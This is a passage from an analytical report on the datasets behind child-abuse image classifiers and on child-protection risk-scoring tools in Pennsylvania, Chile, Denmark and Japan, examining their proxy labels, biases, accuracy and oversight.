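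The dataset already included labels for perceived ethnicity. Of the 2,011 people with such a label, 73% were labelled white, 21% "Latin" and 4% Black, and the rest were labelled Asian or Indian. A separate measure of skin tone, calculated from pixel colour, also showed mostly light skin. Yet the most common victims in reports of child sexual abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls aged 8 to 14, according to a 2019 report by a public human rights agency.

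The two sources may describe different populations. The agency counts abuse reported in Brazil, while the dataset contains images that police seized there, wherever they were made. Forensic experts told Laranjeira and colleagues that most of the abuse images seized in Brazil appear to be foreign, and the researchers suggest this as a possible explanation for the difference. The explanation is plausible but depends on how the experts judge where an image comes from. If they rely partly on what people look like, the argument becomes circular, because they may take a white Brazilian child for a foreigner.

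The labels explain some of the difference. They cover everyone in the dataset, including adults and people in harmless pictures, so 73% is not the share of victims who are white. Some of the people labelled "Latin" might be called brown in Brazil, but even if all of them were, black and brown people would make up only a quarter of the total.

The abuse that people photograph and share may also differ from the abuse that others report, and police may find some kinds of material more easily than others. ECPAT International's *Trends in Online Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2018), a review by a network of child protection organisations, found that most victims in such material were white and disproportionately few were from other ethnic groups. This fits the idea that Brazilian police are seizing foreign images with the same skew. The finding doesn't show that white children suffer more of this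 abuse worldwide, because the records depend on which countries look for the material and share what they find.

The best way to separate these explanations would be to count only the victims, and to compare images of children whom the police have identified with images of those they have not. Each identified child's country would be on record.

The answer affects what counts as a representative dataset. If most seized images are foreign, the dataset may accurately reflect what Brazilian officers find on hard drives. It would still be a poor test of whether a classifier recognises black and brown Brazilian girls, who are probably among the victims those officers are best placed to reach. The dataset includes only 79 Black people. Even if all of them were victims and a classifier found 80% of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 87%.

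### How the youngest-child rule hid teenagers

A rule for recording data can create a gap even when the images are available. Until 2024, the IWF recorded details of only the youngest child in each image. In 2023 it began counting the images that showed more than one child and found that about 10% did, according to Safe Online, which funds work to protect children online. Since January 2024, IWF analysts have recorded every child in an image.

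In its first year, the new rule added 70,898 children to the count. IWF's *Number of Children* gives a total of 370,001 for 2025. The old rule would have left 39,203 of them, or about one in nine, unrecorded. The same child can appear in many images, so these figures count some children more than once.

Under the old rule, a teenager in an image with a younger child was never recorded, so the statistics underestimated teenagers in particular. Safe Online reports that the number of 14- and 15-year-olds doubled under the new method. A training set with age coverage based on the old figures would have included too few teenagers, whose ages are already the hardest to judge.

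Safe Online adds that analysts now record each child's skin tone as well as age and sex. With labels like these, a police force could measure a classifier's accuracy separately for each group without showing the images to anyone new. The IWF also tried to record every child in videos, but stopped because of the time it took and the emotional toll on its analysts. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) says the findings reflect the organisation's own work and should not be read as a measure of global prevalence.

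### When the law changes the right answer

Countries also disagree on which images are illegal, so the same image can need a different label in another country. This adds concept shift to the problems described so far, which could occur even if all countries agreed.

Drawings are the clearest case of legal differences between countries. In Britain, cartoons and other non-photographic images come under a different law from photographs, and the IWF assesses them separately. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that the legal status of fictional depictions and the penalties for them vary around the world. A classifier trained on one country's labels will therefore flag some drawings that are legal in another country, or miss some that are illegal there. INTERPOL uses a "baseline" category, which the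 research institute Childlight includes among its definitions, for material considered illegal internationally. The baseline helps countries share lists, but by design it leaves out images that only some of them prohibit.

Datasets also define their categories differently. The usual criteria for the Brazilian dataset count only people under 13 as children, although the legal age in Brazil is 18. Girls aged 8 to 14 appear most often in Brazilian abuse reports, and a system built to these criteria would treat the 13- and 14-year-olds among them as adults. The Polish hotline Dyżurnet sorts images into ten categories, as *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024) explains, while Britain sorts illegal photographs into three levels of severity. There is no simple way to translate one set of labels into another.

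Labels can also change within one country. In October 2025 the IWF introduced an "exploitative" category for images that fall short of the criminal threshold but still sexualise or victimise a child, and for images of people who are probably children but whose age nobody can confirm. In just over two months, analysts placed more than 72,000 images in this category, including some they had previously assessed as lawful. A classifier trained on the older labels would have learned to treat some of these images as needing no attention.

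Even experts working under the same law may disagree. Laranjeira and colleagues cite a study in which law enforcement experts often differed over whether an image was indecent and over the age group of the person in it, particularly with older adolescents. This disagreement differs from concept shift because it arises within one country. More examples labelled in the same way won't remove it, but extra information sometimes can. IWF's *Ages of Children Identified* says that British police records help analysts confirm the ages of older victims.

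A dataset is more useful abroad if it records facts separately from legal conclusions. The Brazilian dataset partly does this. It records each person's apparent age, so police elsewhere can move the cut-off from 13 to 18 without asking anyone to view the images again. Indecency is harder to break down into facts, so another country would still need its own experts to judge it.

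## Child-protection risk scores carried from New Zealand to Pennsylvania and Chile

An agency can adopt a model trained abroad, or it can import only the design (the statistical method and the choice of what to predict) and train a new model on its own records. Child-protection risk scores have spread between countries in the second way. A research group led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology (AUT) built a predictive risk model for New Zealand, another for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, and a third for Chile.

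### The New Zealand model

The group built its first model in 2012 for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021), a study of the later Chilean system, reports that the model estimated a child's risk of abuse from 132 pieces of data. The ministry never used the model, because the minister refused a trial. *Risk Scoring Children in Chile* (CHRGJ, 2022), from a human rights centre at New York University, reports that the refusal was on ethical grounds and quotes the minister as saying, "These are children, not lab rats." The quoted objection was to experimenting on children, so a more accurate model would not have resolved it.

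### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County asked for proposals in 2014 and gave the contract to a team that included Vaithianathan. The county runs a hotline for teachers, neighbours and others who suspect that someone is mistreating a child. State law requires an investigation if the caller reports abuse or severe neglect. For other calls, a screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Between 2010 and 2016, they decided not to investigate 52% of these calls. Since August 2016, they have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

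In *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) describe building the first version from 76,964 examples, each a child named in a call between 2010 and 2014. County databases supplied the history of the child and everyone else named in the call, including earlier calls, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare payments and behavioural health treatment. This gave more than 800 variables, of which the developers kept 112.

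The developers could not train the model to predict abuse itself. Most investigations did not end in a meaningful finding of whether abuse had occurred, and deaths and near-deaths were too rare to learn from. They used two proxy labels instead. For children whose families the county investigated, the label was removal to foster care within two years, and for the others it was another call within two years. Later versions use only removal. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that a high chance of another call could reflect things other than serious abuse.

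The developers acknowledged that both labels depend on what the county did. Ideally they would have followed children whom no agency had helped or investigated. In the records, a family that received help and kept its child looks like a family that was never dangerous. The removal model also learned from families that screeners had chosen to investigate, but it scores all the other families too.

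The tool's idea of risk comes from hospitals, where doctors use a readmission risk score as a reminder to look beyond the present illness. Similarly, the screener deals with what the caller has just reported, and the Allegheny score adds an estimate of risk over the next two years.

Scores run from 1 to 20, and each score originally covered a twentieth of the children. The screener bases the decision on the highest score of any child in the call. Under the rules the county described in 2024, the default is to investigate if that score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the call. Supervisors can override either default. The investigators who visit the family never see the score, so it can't directly influence their view of whether to remove a child.

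### Whether the score tracks harm

The developers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed had a higher score than one who was not. Random scores would give 50%. The removal model reached 76%, or 77% if it also used race. The version without race reached 77% among Black children and 81% among other children. The overall figure can be lower than both because it also compares children across the two groups. The model for repeat calls had a wider gap, with 67% among Black children and 73% among other children.

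The score was better than a simple rule at identifying children who were later removed. Flagging every call involving someone with at least two other calls in the past year would have selected 21% of calls, and 15% of the children in those calls were later removed. Of the children in the 21% of calls that the model ranked highest, 27% were later removed.

Because removal is only a proxy for abuse, Vaithianathan and colleagues also linked the scores to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The hospital had treated 3.14% of children with a score of 20 for physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those with a score of 1, a 17-fold difference. The difference for accidental falls was only 1.4-fold, so the score does more than identify families who often go to hospital.

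The 17-fold figure probably makes the score look better than it is. It uses the highest score each child ever received, even if that came after the injury, and the injury itself may have led to the call that raised the score. A second comparison avoids this problem by using only calls from the two years before the hospital visit. Children treated for assault had an average score of 15.0, compared with 12.0 for children treated for accidental falls. This difference is smaller, but it is better evidence that the score is related to violence.

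There is less evidence on deaths. The developers could score 18 calls that came before a child's death or critical injury from maltreatment, and half of these scored 15 or more. If scores were spread evenly, about 30% would have scored that high. With only 18 cases, the difference could be due to chance.

### Racial gaps and overrides

The county's claim that the tool reduces racial disparities is based mainly on a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023). They compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and used calls that the tool did not affect to account for other changes over the same period. Among the highest-risk calls, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among children whose families the county investigated, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Grimon and Mills (2022) ran a randomised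 trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, and found that the gap in investigations halved. The trial is stronger evidence that such a tool can cause the reduction, but it was carried out in a different county.

A less favourable analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), found that the Allegheny tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents.

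The findings on race can both be right, because Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how much the gap changed, while the ACLU examined the gap while the tool was in use. Equal treatment at each score can leave a gap overall. Suppose 30% of Black children and 15% of white children have high scores, and screeners investigate 70% of high-scoring cases and 40% of the rest, whatever the child's race. They will investigate 49% of the Black children and 44.5% of the white children. Whether that gap is fair depends on whether the higher scores reflect greater danger or closer past attention from the authorities. Removal records can't show which is true, since both would lead to more removals.

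The finding on disability is easier to explain, because the first version used behavioural health diagnoses and supplemental security income payments, a benefit for disabled and older people with low incomes. A disabled parent may therefore have a longer record than a non-disabled parent who treats their child the same way.

Screeners do not simply follow the score. An early study by Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a fault that made the tool show some wrong scores in its first year. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong scores they were shown. They evidently used other information, such as the caller's account and the family's records. The county takes this as a sign of careful use.

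Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed screeners and found that they did not know which data went into the score, and that some felt under pressure to follow it. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to learn how it worked. Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held discussions with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, and most of the responses were negative. Participants feared more surveillance and thought the money would do more good if given to families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that the concerns did not appear justified, and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the charge of racism but does not address the objections to surveillance or cost.

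### What reached Chile

Sebastián Piñera's programme for his 2018–2022 presidency promised a "Childhood Alert" system to find children at risk early. After he took office in March 2018, the director of a laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez invited Vaithianathan to Chile, where she met officials from the social development ministry. The ministry put the work out to tender that September and in October chose the only bidder, a joint venture between the university and AUT's commercial arm. *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, by CSDA, Vaithianathan's research centre at AUT, describes a three-month contract, but Valderrama reports that the work continued until the end of June 2019. By then the ministry was piloting the system, Sistema Alerta Niñez, through new local children's offices.

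| | Allegheny County, first version | Chile, 2019 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a score | Children named in a call to the hotline | In principle, every child in the country |
| Training data | 76,964 examples from calls, 2010–2014 | Records on about 3.9 million children, 2016–2018 |
| Variables considered | More than 800 | 280 |
| Main outcome | Removal, or another call, within two years | Separation from the family within two years |
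| Effect of a high score | An investigation, unless a supervisor overrides it | An invitation to accept help |

The developers fitted the Chilean model to Chilean records and used no weights from Pennsylvania, so its predictions reflect how often separations occur in Chile and which local circumstances come before them. However, the two projects shared staff and methods. Two of Vaithianathan's colleagues on the Chilean project also worked on the second Allegheny version, described in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). Both projects tried LASSO regression, a method that discards variables that add little to the prediction, and the Chilean team chose it partly because of its experience elsewhere. Both also used the same two-year period and took removal as the main outcome.

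Training on local data can correct for a different base rate and for different links between family circumstances and removals, but not for a poor choice of outcome, because the new model learns to predict local authorities' decisions instead of foreign ones. In Allegheny the outcome was placement in foster care, while in Chile "separation" also covered young people in custody, unless the developers used a narrower definition that excluded them.

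The biggest change was in how the authorities would use the score. In Allegheny, the score is used after somebody has called about a child. In Chile, the system ranks children whose families may never have asked for help or come to anyone's attention, and a local office works down the list. A case manager tries three times within ten working days to reach the family, and the family can refuse. In November 2020, 56.8% of the children the offices were helping had come from the predictive list, and the rest had come from alerts raised by local professionals or a public programme for mothers and young children.

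### Families that leave few records

Much of the Chilean data comes from public services. Of the 280 variables, 75 describe contact with SENAME (then the national child-protection service), 39 come from the programme for mothers and young children, and 32 come from a registry of households that apply for state benefits. That registry covers about three-quarters of the population. Better-off families use these services less, so the state knows less about their children.

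The tool's data include children from richer families, so CHRGJ goes too far in saying that it "completely ignores wealthier groups". The developers had data on 3.9 million children under 16, which must be nearly all the children of that age in a country of 17.6 million people. The data included the civil registry and private school records. Many of the entries for richer children are blank, however. About 80% of all the children, for example, did not appear in the risk records of the programme for mothers and young children.

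The developers replaced missing values with zeros. A child whose mother was never asked about a problem in pregnancy therefore has the same value in that column as a child whose mother had no such problem. Extra columns marked when a whole source was missing, but they couldn't supply the information it would have contained.

In their final report, the developers warned of "reduced capability for identifying children at high risk from a higher socioeconomic level" and said the model might overestimate the risk in poorer families. Their tests confirmed the first problem, as the model found a smaller share of the separated children in higher socioeconomic groups. The tests probably understate this problem because they count only separations that the state recorded. If a wealthy family hides abuse, a low score for the child counts as correct. The developers also lacked a socioeconomic classification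 for 28.5% of the children.

They tried leaving out the SENAME variables, but in most age groups the model then found fewer of the children who were later separated. They argued instead that the bias mattered less in Chile, because a high score leads only to an offer of help, and recommended telling front-line staff about the bias. This is a reasonable answer for a poor family whose score is too high, though an unexpected visit from a case manager can still be upsetting. It does little for a child in a rich family whose score is too low, because the family gets no offer.

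Allegheny's records have a similar weakness in principle, since data on welfare payments and jail bookings contain little about prosperous families. But a call to the hotline there brings a child to the screener's attention even if the family has a short record.

### How accurate the Chilean prototype was

The single Chilean model for all ages scored between 92% and 95% on the measure that gave 76% in Allegheny, but it had an easier task, so the higher score does not make it the better model. In Allegheny, the measure compares children who have already been reported, while in Chile it compares a separated child with any other child in the country. Most of those other children had never been in contact with child protection, so they were easy to tell apart from the separated children.

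The developers also checked what share of the children who were later separated had scores in the top 5%. It was between 68.5% and 77.5%, depending on age, but only between 40.1% and 63.2% without the SENAME variables. The test population included children already in the SENAME network or the courts, who are probably the easiest to identify. The local offices do not take on these children, because other services are responsible for them. A relative's SENAME record can still help the model identify other children, but its accuracy for the children the offices contact is unknown.

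Valderrama notes that the developers did not publish a false positive rate. An example shows why it would be useful. The top 5% of 3.9 million children is about 196,000. If one child in 200 were separated within two years, that would be about 19,600 children. If the model flagged 74% of them, about 14,500 flags would be correct, and more than nine in ten of the flagged children would not have been separated. An office that offers family support might accept that, since many of the others may need help too, but the score would be weak evidence about any one family.

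Deaths provided an outside check on the model, as hospital records did in Allegheny. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 25.2% of deaths in the next two years. Among four- and five-year-olds, they accounted for 4.8%, about what picking 5% of children at random would give. This makes the evidence linking the score to real harm weaker in Chile than in Pennsylvania, although the score could still identify abuse among young children, since deaths from all causes, including illness, are a poor measure of it.

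### Race and indigenous families

The developers tested the Allegheny model separately on Black children and on all other children. In Chile they tested for differences by socioeconomic level. CHRGJ quotes them as writing that concerns about racial disparities applied to countries such as the United States, and that "in the local Chilean context, we frankly don't see similar concerns about race".

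In the 2017 census, nearly 2.2 million Chileans, or about 12% of the population, identified as indigenous, most of them as Mapuche. CHRGJ points out that indigenous groups have the highest poverty rates in the country. Many of the model's variables, such as unemployment and burglaries in the neighbourhood, are closely related to poverty, so the model will probably give indigenous children higher scores on average. Social workers' prejudices may also have affected the child-protection records from which the model learned.

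This is a good reason to look for a disparity, but CHRGJ infers the effect from poverty rates and has no scores to compare. Checking is difficult because the ministry refused to give Valderrama a breakdown of the flagged children by sex, age, socioeconomic level, migrant background and disability, saying that this might identify individuals. A fair test would compare the errors for indigenous and other children at similar levels of income. If the model flagged more indigenous children only because more of them were poor, the two groups would have similar scores within each income level, and the dispute would be about using poverty to predict risk. If differences remained within each level, prejudice in the records would be a more likely cause.

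### The tools in 2025 and 2026

The Allegheny tool still appears to be in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, online in October 2026, describes staff using the score in their decisions. According to the page, the county has also helped other places judge whether such a tool would suit them.

The Chilean system is harder to trace because its name has changed or disappeared. According to the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Monitoreo y Seguimiento Oferta Pública 2021*, the pilot offices served families whom Sistema Alerta Niñez had flagged and who agreed to take part. A law of March 2022 gave the offices a permanent legal basis and required them to detect risks to children with a "targeting instrument". The children's ombudsman, the Defensoría de la Niñez, reports in *Balance inicial a la implementación de las Oficinas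 Locales de la Niñez* (2025) that the decree regulating this instrument appeared in February 2023 and that the offices had spread from 12 pilot municipalities to 276 by the end of 2024.

In March 2026, Chile published a resolution, Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información* (2026), that makes the instrument part of the ministry's information system on children. The resolution allows officials to process a child's data for this purpose before the child has any contact with a local office. It does not mention Alerta Niñez, but the instrument has the same purpose and comes from the same part of the ministry, so it is probably the same system or its successor. It is unclear whether the 2019 model still calculates the scores.

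In June 2026, Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) reported on a survey by Chile's transparency council of automated systems. The entry for the office responsible for the child score lists its household registry but not the score. The office may no longer use the score, or it may not count a ranked list as an automated decision.

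### Was Chile an easier target?

CHRGJ argues that tools judged too harmful in richer countries spread to poorer ones, which their makers see as an "easier target". The Chilean model did come from the group whose work New Zealand had refused. Its developers wrote that public acceptance would be "simpler" in Chile because people were used to the state using their data to decide who gets benefits.

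Oversight was weaker in Chile as well. The ministry set no ethical criteria for judging bids. The developers held only five interviews with Chilean experts. They also interviewed three foreign experts, two from Vaithianathan's centre and one from Allegheny County. The developers recommended wider consultation, but Valderrama found no sign that it took place, and key officials refused to be interviewed. Allegheny published its methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but the ethical review that the county calls independent was written by two members of the team that won the contract, the academics Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill.

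Allegheny County and Chile both had a government that wanted a score and had already linked its records on families, which may matter more to the design's spread than how strongly people object. In Chile, Piñera had promised an alert system before Vaithianathan's first visit. Weak opposition does not explain the spread. Virginia Eubanks attacked the Allegheny tool in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, and the ACLU later criticized it too, but the county kept it. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado have since introduced similar tools.

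The evidence supports the claim that Chile examined the design less closely, but not the claim that the developers went there for that reason. Testing the second claim would require knowing which governments the developers approached and which refused. If refusals were as common in poorer countries as in richer ones, the "easier target" explanation would look weak. Refusals are much harder to trace than adoptions, though, and New Zealand's is known largely because of a minister's remark about lab rats.

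## Child-protection tools built on local records in Denmark and Japan

Unlike the Chilean developers, who fitted a foreign design to Chilean records, researchers in Denmark and Japan built risk scores from the files of the child-protection services that were meant to use them. The scores still had serious faults, even though this approach should avoid most of the mismatches that arise when a system moves between countries. Plans for wider use were postponed in both countries.

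### How the Danish score works

Danish schools, hospitals, police and other public bodies must notify the municipality when they are worried about a child. Municipal staff then have 24 hours to judge whether the child is in immediate danger. Notifications rose by 41.8% between 2015 and 2019. Danish researchers, inspired by the Allegheny tool, built a model called Decision Support to help with this first assessment. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, audited the model after obtaining its formula through a freedom of information request.

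The developers began with about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015 and nearly 300 variables from national registers. The registers don't record maltreatment itself, so the developers used three proxy labels. They counted a child as maltreated if any of these things happened within 180 days of a notification:

- The authorities placed the child outside the home.
- The authorities received a severe notification, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse of the child, a crime by the child, or a parent's substance abuse.
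- The municipality began a preventive measure. In Danish law, these range from practical help for the family to a place in a youth club.

The developers used LASSO, the method tried in Allegheny and Chile, to choose nine variables, and ordinary regression to set their weights. The published formula uses standardised units. Converted into ordinary ones, it works like this:

| Item | Effect on the raw score |
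|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.0354 |
| Each year of the child's age | +0.0112 |
| Each notification in the past 180 days | +0.0327 |
| Each notification in the past 90 days (in addition) | +0.0116 |
| Current notification: crime by the child | +0.0601 |
| Current notification: physical or sexual abuse | +0.1485 |
| Current notification: parent's substance abuse | +0.1020 |
| Each intervention in the past 180 days | +0.0648 |
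| Each placement outside the home in the past five years | +0.0279 |
| Each placement in the past year (in addition) | −0.0011 |

The developers then divided the raw scores into ten equal groups, numbered 1 to 10. A score of 10 means that the child is in the top tenth of notifications. That group starts at a raw score of 0.237, so a 10 does not mean the child is almost certainly in danger.

### An infant and a 17-year-old

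An infant with no history who is reported as a victim of physical or sexual abuse gets a raw score of −0.0354 + 0.1485, or about 0.113, which gives a score of 6. A 17-year-old with no history who is reported for something outside the three weighted types, such as skipping school, gets a raw score of −0.0354 + 17 × 0.0112, or about 0.155, which gives a score of 8.

Hansen and colleagues get higher scores in their own examples because they include the current notification in the counts for the past 90 and 180 days. The infant then scores 8 and the 17-year-old 9. But their list of variables describes these as counts of "prior" notifications, and a case from the model's trial suggests that the list is right. The model gave a two-year-old reported for neglect a score of 1, but the lowest possible score for a two-year-old would have been 2 if the model had counted the current notification. The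 17-year-old scores higher than the infant under either method.

The age term causes this. An abuse report adds as much to the raw score as 13 years of age. If both children were 9.6 years old, the average age in the data, the abused child would score 9 and the other child 4.

Age has this much weight largely because of the proxy labels. Danish authorities have mostly placed older children outside the home, especially those aged 14 to 17, so a model that learns from placements will rate teenagers as higher risk. Crimes by the child also counted as maltreatment, and infants can't commit crimes.

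The model made the problem worse by giving age a single weight. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, report that most removals in Denmark involve teenagers or newborns. With a single weight, the risk score can only rise or fall steadily with age, so it could reflect the high rate among teenagers but not the one among newborns.

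Hansen and colleagues suggest another cause. The training data left out children who had never had a notification, and they argue that including these children would have made the model less likely to rely on age. But the tool scores only children with a notification, so adding the rest of the country's children would have made the data less representative of the children it scores.

### What the audit could and could not establish

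Hansen and colleagues did not see the training data, the code or any test results for the version used in the trial, because the developers declined their requests. They found a performance figure only for an earlier version. That version ranked a child with a positive label above a child without one about 75% of the time, close to the 76% for Allegheny's first removal model.

The audit found that information had leaked from the test data into training, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The developers had standardised the variables using all the records before setting aside 30% of them for testing. This mistake was probably small, since the averages of 120,000 records barely change when 30% are left out. A worse leak would occur if notifications about the same child were in both the training and test data, but Hansen and colleagues could not check the code for this.

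They also object that severe notifications are both an input and an outcome, which they say makes the model self-fulfilling. Using a current abuse report to predict a later one is reasonable as long as only later reports count as outcomes, and the formula suggests that only later ones did. If each abuse report had counted as its own outcome, every case with an abuse report would have had a positive label, and the weight for an abuse report would have been close to 0.9 instead of 0.15.

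The concern about feedback is more convincing. Social workers decide on placements and preventive measures, so a high score could lead to a placement that then counts as evidence that the score was right.

Preventive measures are also a poor sign of maltreatment. As in Chile, wealthier families leave fewer records. In Denmark this is because they can buy similar help privately. Municipalities with more poverty also tend to start more measures. Hansen and colleagues could not find out which measures the developers had counted. The constant in a regression of this type should equal the average outcome. In the model's formula it is 0.1175, which implies that about 12% of notifications had a positive label. In the 2016 and 2017 records that Rosholm and colleagues studied, preventive services followed 15.3% of notifications within four months, so the developers of the first model probably counted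 only some of the measures. The 12% is also far below the audit's rough estimate of 70%, which compares national totals for two groups that may contain different children.

### The trial in two municipalities

Social workers in Silkeborg and Hjørring tried the model on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. They scored each child themselves, then saw the model's score and could change their own. They changed their score in 21% of cases.

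For a 16-year-old reported for a crime, the social worker first gave a score of 4, but raised it to 8 after seeing the model's score of 10. For a two-year-old reported for neglect, the social worker gave a score of 9 and kept it despite the model's score of 1. Hansen and colleagues don't know what happened to either child, so it is impossible to say whether following the model helped in the first case or would have done harm in the second.

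A social worker and the model would often have given different scores even if they had ranked all the children in the same order, because their scores were distributed differently. About half of the social workers' final scores were 5, 6 or 7, while the model's scale put a tenth of the training notifications at each score.

The social workers also told a researcher that for each notification they first ask whether the child is safe now, and then what will happen in the long term if the family gets no help. A single score can't express both judgements, because a child may be safe tonight but badly in need of support over the next year.

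### The developers' rebuilt model

The model's developers, Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues, describe the project as research in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* (2024) and say that the model plays no part in real casework. They write that social workers in the first trial used it on notifications they had already decided. The team has since rebuilt the model with notifications from 2016 and 2017. It now uses a single proxy label, placement outside the home, a choice the developers call "definitely debatable".

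To correct for age, the developers now compare each child's predicted risk with that of other children of the same age. Every age group therefore has the same share of high scores, and a 17-year-old no longer scores higher than an infant just for being older. This is a clear improvement, but it assumes that serious risk is equally common at every age. The model also continues to learn from the authorities' past decisions within each age group.

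The rebuilt model ranks a removed child above one who was not removed about 86% of the time, according to Rosholm and colleagues. They split the data by mother so that siblings, and repeat notifications about the same child, were never in both the training and test sets. About 18% of notifications with a score of 10 led to a removal within four months, compared with close to zero for scores of 5 or below.

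A simpler version with seven variables reached 82%. Six describe earlier notifications, services or removals. Much of the model's accuracy therefore comes from predicting that the authorities will act again in families they already know.

Children with high scores were also more likely to later have mental illness, face criminal charges and miss school without authorisation. The pattern was similar among children for whom the authorities had done nothing, so removals can't be the whole explanation. This is good evidence that the score reflects serious difficulties in a child's life. Rosholm and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim it directly predicts maltreatment, which they can't observe.

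The developers also found that children from better-off families were much less likely to be removed than other children with the same score. They leave social and economic status out of the model, but this doesn't correct the labels. If social workers have been slow to remove children from better-off homes, some maltreated children are labelled safe in the records. Villumsen and colleagues point out that these families may instead have relatives and other resources that make it safe for a child to stay at home. The records can't show which explanation is right.

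The two papers differ on whether the current notification affects the rebuilt score. Rosholm and colleagues list its type and severity among the inputs, while Villumsen and colleagues write that its contents have no effect on the score. If Villumsen and colleagues are right, an infant reported for sexual abuse would get the same score as one with the same history reported for something minor.

As of 2024, the developers had postponed a second trial and a randomised study because of doubts about their legality. *Three Roads to Rome* (Jørgensen, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate project in the municipality of Gladsaxe that combined data on health, housing and other matters to find vulnerable children. That project also stopped, over the legality of linking such data.

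### The 39% score in Mie

Japan's child guidance centres investigate reports of abuse and can take a child into temporary custody, usually for up to two months. After two infants died in Mie prefecture in 2012, the prefecture's centres developed a standard risk-assessment sheet. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) reports that AIST, a national research institute, used about 6,000 Mie cases from 2013 to 2018 to build a system called AiCAN, which all the prefecture's centres began using in July 2020.

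Staff enter the details of a new case on a tablet, and the system compares them with past cases to estimate, among other things, how severe the abuse is and how likely it is to happen again. According to AIST's *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021), the system was built partly because around 40% of Japan's child welfare officers had less than three years' experience.

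In May 2023, a four-year-old girl in the city of Tsu died, and police later arrested her mother on suspicion of causing the fatal injuries. The Japan Times reported in July 2023 that the prefecture had decided not to take the girl into custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment", and that the system used data from around 13,000 past cases.

This account is wrong because staff made their decision before they ran the assessment. The girl's nursery had reported suspected abuse in February 2022. The bruising was slight and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance, so staff decided to monitor the family instead of taking the girl into custody. They ran the assessment the next day, and it gave a figure of 39%. Mie Prefecture's child-death review committee (2024) found that the system's analysis had played almost no part in the decision, and login records showed no sign that the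 caseworker or their superiors had looked at it that day.

The 39% was the share of past cases with similar entries on the risk sheet in which staff had taken the child into custody, not the chance that the girl would come to harm. It therefore summarised the prefecture's own decisions, which depend on more than danger. Kishimoto and Kudo note that centres often can't take a child because their shelters are full, and Mie's two shelters had 35 places in total. If 60 of 100 similar children had been in serious danger but staff had found room for only 39, the system would still have given 39%.

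The figure then stayed the same for more than a year because staff could not meet the mother and daughter and had nothing new to enter. The lack of new information was a warning sign that the old figure did not reflect. Slides by the Mie Child Guidance Center list losing contact with a family under guidance among 15 reasons to consider custody.

The review committee recommended making better use of the system, so the prefecture told staff to make sure they check its risk assessments. This might bring a forgotten case back to someone's attention, but it would not change what the percentage measures. Mie Prefecture's plan for 2026–2029 describes a wider response, including changes to its child-protection ordinance that took effect in July 2025.

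### Japan's national tool

Japan's Children and Families Agency developed a separate national tool. Kishimoto and Kudo cite press reports that it cost about ¥1 billion from fiscal 2021 onwards and was trained on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff answered 91 questions about a case, and the tool gave scores from 0 to 100 for the need for temporary custody and the risk of further abuse.

*Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the tool had been wrong in about 60% of test cases. The Nomura Research Institute's test report, *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025), explains what counted as wrong. Child guidance centres run by ten local authorities entered 100 past cases in September and October 2024, and senior staff judged whether the scores seemed right.

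| Senior staff's judgement | Custody score | Further-abuse score |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide | 8 | 3 |
| Could not judge | 1 | 5 |

An "error" therefore meant a disagreement with experienced staff, and nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children. The staff already knew the cases, which may have made the right decision seem more obvious than it was at the time. The authorities had also chosen the cases to cover different kinds of abuse and different custody decisions, so the error rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than 60%. The test did not measure how often senior staff from two centres would disagree, which would have been a useful comparison.

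The errors are still worrying because staff judged the custody score too low three times as often as too high, and some of the low scores were for children who clearly needed protection. Staff feared that such scores would especially mislead inexperienced colleagues. In April 2023, nearly half of Japan's child welfare officers had less than three years' experience.

Nomura's explanation is that the questions left out too much. The tool had nowhere to record some important facts, such as whether a child feared a parent or could stay safely at a grandparent's home. It could record weight loss from neglect only if it was extreme. Other questions recorded whether something was present but not how serious it was, so a scratch could produce the same answer as a set of old and new bruises, and one minor past report the same answer as a series of serious ones.

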